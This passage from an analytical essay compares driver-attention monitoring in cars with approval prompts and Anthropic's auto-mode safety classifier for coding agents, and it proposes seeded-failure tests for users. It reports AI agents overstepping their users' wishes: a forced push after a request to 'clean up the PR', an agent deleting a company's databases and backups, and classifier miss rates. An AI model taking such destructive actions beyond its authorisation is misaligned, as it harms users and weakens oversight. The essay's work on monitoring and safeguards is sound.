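A fairer division would hold users responsible for what they can control and companies responsible for failures that attentive users usually miss. A driver who reaches for a phone or floors the accelerator would be liable. If tests show that trained developers miss 60% of deletions on remote servers, the company should pay for those deletions unless the user had switched off the safeguards. Someone would have to measure how often users catch such failures, but current law discourages companies from doing so because a poor result is evidence that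 they foresaw the harm. Legislators could remove that deterrent by creating a legal presumption that users would have missed the failure, unless the company can show from its own tests that similar users usually catch it.

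## Supervising the users after release

Test results only show how users performed on the day of the test. In the month-long driving studies, some people grew careless within weeks. Upgrading the agent can also change which failures users have to catch. A company can try to maintain users' performance by monitoring their attention and penalising lapses. It can also ask them for fewer and better decisions, or have software do the routine checking.

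### How a car checks for attention

The older method measures turning force on the steering wheel. It misses a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it, but counts a nudge from a knee as a hand. The newer method points a camera at the driver's face. AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) tested four popular models on a California highway. It found that when drivers looked down with their hands off the wheel, cars with cameras warned them 50 seconds sooner, a difference of 0.9 miles at 65 mph.

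Tesla combines the two methods. According to its owner's manual, the cabin camera monitors whether the driver's eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take over. If the camera has no clear view of the driver's hands and arms, a message on the screen prompts the driver to push the wheel slightly. A driver who ignores repeated warnings loses FSD for the rest of the trip. If they still don't steer, the car turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop.

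A camera would not have flagged the Volvo drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it. It can also miss more obvious lapses. Tesla says its monitoring still works when the driver wears sunglasses, but *Tesla FSD Foiled By Sunglasses On Driver Asleep At The Wheel* (Hughes, 2026) reports that it missed a sleeping driver in sunglasses on a Canadian mountain pass. *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes dozens of dangerous cases in the United States and Canada. These reports don't show how often the monitoring fails, because drivers whom the car wakes in time rarely make the news. Tesla warns owners that the absence of a warning doesn't mean it is safe to stop paying attention.

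Other manufacturers have similar problems. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* finds that many cars don't adequately check whether the driver is looking at the road, and that many remind drivers too late or too weakly.

### What drivers learn from reminders

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot checked the driver's attention only through the steering wheel. It began with a silent message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, it beeped, then sounded a continuous alarm, slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

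The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the silent message. Sixteen ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

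Drivers had learned to stop the warnings without paying more attention. The researchers' cameras showed that, around the silent reminders, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1, and the share spent looking away from the road was 9 points higher. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder ended. If Tesla had looked only at escalated warnings, it would have concluded that the drivers were improving. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey blames the design, since drivers will nudge the wheel every few seconds if they learn from the system that this counts as paying attention.

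The reminders themselves distracted drivers. While one was showing, drivers looked at the road 56% of the time, down from 77% just before, mostly because they were looking at the screen. About half of the silent reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel.

Mueller and colleagues still consider escalating warnings and lockouts worthwhile, because drivers responded to them and lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth. But most of the lockouts came from one driver, and the researchers studied behaviour only in the seconds around each warning and didn't measure whether drivers caught failures. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, so they may not have understood the penalty.

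Cabin cameras have made nudging the wheel less useful, but drivers can presumably learn how long they can look away before getting a warning. A company should therefore not treat fewer warnings as evidence of better supervision unless an independent measure, such as a sample of video or a seeded failure, also shows improvement.

### Tesla's suspensions

Tesla also suspends drivers who accumulate forced disengagements, which it calls strikeouts. The penalty has become lighter over time:

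| Date | Penalty |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | Removal from FSD Beta, with no date for return |
| January 2023 | About two weeks without FSD Beta after five forced disengagements |
| Later in 2023 | About one week |
| December 2023 | One week without Autopilot after three or five, depending on the car |
| September 2025 | One week after five, but Tesla forgives one after 3.5 days instead of seven |

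*Tesla will kick owners out of FSD beta program after strikeouts* (John, 2021) reported Tesla's first rule. *Tesla Announces 2-Week Full Self-Driving Ban To Combat Inattentiveness* (Neff, 2023) notes that the fixed two-week ban was more lenient than the earlier practice, under which owners waited weeks or months at Tesla's discretion. *Tesla has reduced the FSD suspension to one week* (Not Tesla App) covers the next cut, and *Tesla Lowers Autopilot and FSD Strike Forgiveness Window to 3.5 Days* (Tesla North, 2025) covers the latest change.

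The forgiveness rule may matter more than the length of the suspension. Under the seven-day rule, a driver with one forced disengagement every four days would have reached five on day 16. Under the current rule, the same driver could have about 90 forced disengagements a year and never be suspended. George McGee, the driver in the *Benavides* case, had 23 lockouts in three months, or about one every four days. If they had been evenly spaced, he would never have been suspended under the current rule. They probably came in clusters, which would have triggered a suspension.

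Tesla introduced the Autopilot suspension as part of a recall over controls that might not prevent misuse. By January 2026, 99% of the 2.03 million recalled cars had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) counted 20 crashes in cars with the update, but this count can't show whether the update reduced the crash rate without the number of miles driven. The agency's testers also found no difference in when the warnings began between updated and older software when the cabin camera was covered.

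A penalty can also lead users to misbehave where it doesn't apply. The trade blog TeslaMagz reports that Tesla shortened the forgiveness period because some drivers were turning FSD off to use their phones without risking a strike. Tesla sensibly doesn't penalise drivers for taking over, since that would teach them to hesitate. But it applies suspensions to the car rather than the driver, so one member of a household can lose access because of another. It also keeps billing subscribers during a suspension, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man's Full Self-Driving For 5 Days*.

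Other messages from the company weaken the penalty. In December 2025, a Tesla owner asked Musk about texting while FSD drove. Musk answered "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", although Tesla's manual prohibited drivers from using handheld devices (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). Alexandra Mueller of IIHS replied that safety assessments of the system would no longer apply if drivers texted while using it. The Drive reports that Tesla's app now counts "streaks" of FSD use, which reward driving with the system on, whether or not the driver is watching.

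Tesla does not appear to have published evidence that suspended drivers return more attentive. Comparing their behaviour before and after the suspension would be misleading, because drivers will probably do better after an unusually bad fortnight anyway. A fairer test would compare drivers who reached five forced disengagements with drivers who stopped at four.

### Making it easy to step in

The design of the controls can also affect how willing people are to intervene. Some cars let the driver steer a little within the lane while the automation stays on, but others stop steering as soon as the driver starts. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. They watched videos from the driver's seat and said what they would do. Owners whose cars allowed shared steering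 were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would stay hands-free when about to pass a truck and trailer touching the lane line, and 48% less likely if the trailer was weaving.

Most owners believed their cars allowed shared steering, whether or not the cars did, so knowledge of the design doesn't explain the difference. Mueller suggests that people become reluctant to intervene if they have to reactivate the system each time they do. The owners only stated what they intended to do, and Ford and Nissan owners may differ from Tesla and General Motors owners in other ways. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it probably applies to coding agents too, because a developer who would have to restart a two-hour job after refusing one command has a good reason to approve it.

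### Asking for fewer and better decisions

Claude Code users reject plans 13 times as often as permission prompts, so a company could ask them to approve the plan and leave the individual steps to software. How well this works depends on how specific the plan is. A plan to "permanently delete these 14 branches from the remote server" includes details a user could object to, while "clean up old branches" is as easy to approve in a plan as in a prompt.

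A precise plan would also help an automated check. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had allowed, and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. In one example, a user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes. That did not authorise a forced push, which overwrites the project's shared history. If the approved plan had listed every irreversible step, the classifier could have blocked any that weren't on the list.

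Nobody appears to have measured how often users catch a harmful step in a plan. A company could find out by occasionally planting such steps, as it does with commands. It should place some of them deep in long plans, where users are likely to skim.

Restricting what the agent can reach protects users even when they aren't paying attention. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro forbid the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. If the restrictions block too much ordinary work, developers will be tempted to remove them. Forbidding an action also works better than having the agent ask for permission, which the participants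 in Yan's experiment usually granted.

Making actions reversible gives the user more time to catch mistakes. The agent that wiped out PocketOS's data took nine seconds, but if the storage system had kept deleted databases for a week, somebody who noticed the next morning could still have recovered the data. The agent must not be able to delete the spare copy too, as it did with PocketOS's backups. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check on each edit because developers can review the changes later and undo them through version control.

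This approach doesn't work for every kind of harm. An engineer can restore a deleted file and replace a leaked password, but can't take back a confidential report that a stranger has read. Drivers can't undo it when a car runs a red light either, so the approach doesn't help them.

### Moving the routine check to software

In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier reviews most actions that could do damage. A fast filter, tuned to block too much, checks each action first, and the classifier then reasons more carefully about anything flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. Anthropic also suspends users' broadest standing permissions, such as those that let any Python script run, because commands they cover would otherwise skip the classifier.

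The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The two rates give a sensitivity, d′, of about 3.6, compared with roughly 0.8 for the paid testers. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because the rates come from different sets of actions. False alarms cause little disruption, since the agent usually tries another way. Outside researchers attacked the classifier with planted harmful actions, and Anthropic strengthened it in response.

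Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default a week later in most other Claude apps on its individual and team plans. This probably extends auto mode to many people who could not have judged a shell command even if asked to approve it.

Anthropic studied real sessions from May and June 2026, when auto mode was still optional. The sample included only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how much harm an action did, and again on how explicitly the user had asked for that action. A harm score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm (7 or above) that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual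 approval and 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode.

The difference may reflect the work being done as much as the quality of the checks. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if both checks are equally good. However, Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested, including levels below production damage, which counts against this explanation.

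The percentages also depend on how often each type of session gets flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose its systems flag 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 in every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 manual sessions and 0.72 auto mode sessions per 1,000, making auto mode slightly worse. Auto mode sessions may also include more work, in which case comparing harm per session would overstate auto mode's relative risk. The model that graded the sessions could also miss some of the same problems as the classifier. The flagged sessions are therefore weaker evidence than the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which people and software were given the same commands.

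The case for auto mode as the new default is strong for users who were approving almost everything, but Anthropic concedes that the mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully.

Users still do some of the checking. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. The user then has to judge an agent that keeps attempting actions the classifier flags as dangerous, possibly after not watching for hours. Bainbridge described a similar situation, in which automation leaves people the hardest cases and little practice. The approval prompt should at least show what the classifier blocked and why.

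Some users also keep some decisions for themselves. A Nuro engineer uses auto mode for all his own coding, but reads Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they are probably more careful than most. Dividing the work this way is sensible, provided nobody treats the software's approval as proof of safety. At Penda, a third of the treatment plans with a green tick still contained an error.

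### Deciding whether users still count as a safeguard

The programme's owner should set the rules for these decisions before seeing the results, to reduce the temptation to explain them away. Suppose 200 developers use an agent with an automated check, the target catch rate is 80%, and each developer gets one seeded failure a month. The seeded failures should imitate harmful actions that the check misses, because users add nothing by catching what it would have blocked. If the check blocks 89% of harmful actions and users catch 80% of the rest, together they stop 97.8%. The total falls to 89.6% if users catch only 5% of what the check misses.

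With 200 seeds, 172 or more catches put the whole 95% confidence interval above the target, and 148 or fewer put it below. The company can also divide the seeds equally among four kinds of failure, 50 of each. For a single kind, 34 or fewer catches would be clearly below target.

One seed a month is too few to judge an individual, so a developer who misses two in a row should take a test of 20 seeds in a sandbox. Someone who really catches 80% has a 4% chance of missing two in a row, so about eight of the 200 developers would have to take the test each month through bad luck alone. If the company suspends people who catch 12 or fewer, it will wrongly suspend about 3% of test-takers who really catch 80%, and correctly suspend 87% of those who catch only half. Suspension should remove the agent's access to live systems but leave it available in the sandbox, where the developer can practise.

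If the company stops counting users as a safeguard, it should recalculate the expected number of missed failures with the users' catch rate set to zero. It can keep selling the product only if the software and the restrictions alone keep that number acceptable. Users can still approve actions to keep the work on track.

The same decisions apply to drivers and clinicians, but the measurements differ. A carmaker would have to test a random sample of owners in a simulator, and a clinic could compare the notes clinicians write before and after they see the software's advice.

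| Measured result | Decision |
|---|---|
| At least 172 of 200 seeds caught, and no more than 5% of harmless test actions refused | Continue |
| 149 to 171 caught | Continue for now, and add next month's seeds before deciding |
| More than 5% of harmless test actions refused | Make the prompts clearer and retrain |
| 34 or fewer of 50 caught for one kind of failure | Retrain on that kind, and block it or require a second approval meanwhile |
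| 148 or fewer of 200 caught | Retrain everyone, and restrict the agent until they pass a new test |
| One user misses two seeds in a row | Give that user the 20-seed test |
| One user catches 12 or fewer of 20 | Suspend, retrain and retest that user |
| One user deliberately defeats the monitoring | Suspend that user immediately |
| Still 148 or fewer of 200 caught after retraining | Stop counting users as a safeguard |
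| Major upgrade to the agent | Treat earlier results as out of date and test again |
| Fewer warnings, lockouts or complaints, with no seeded test | Draw no conclusion about the catch rate |
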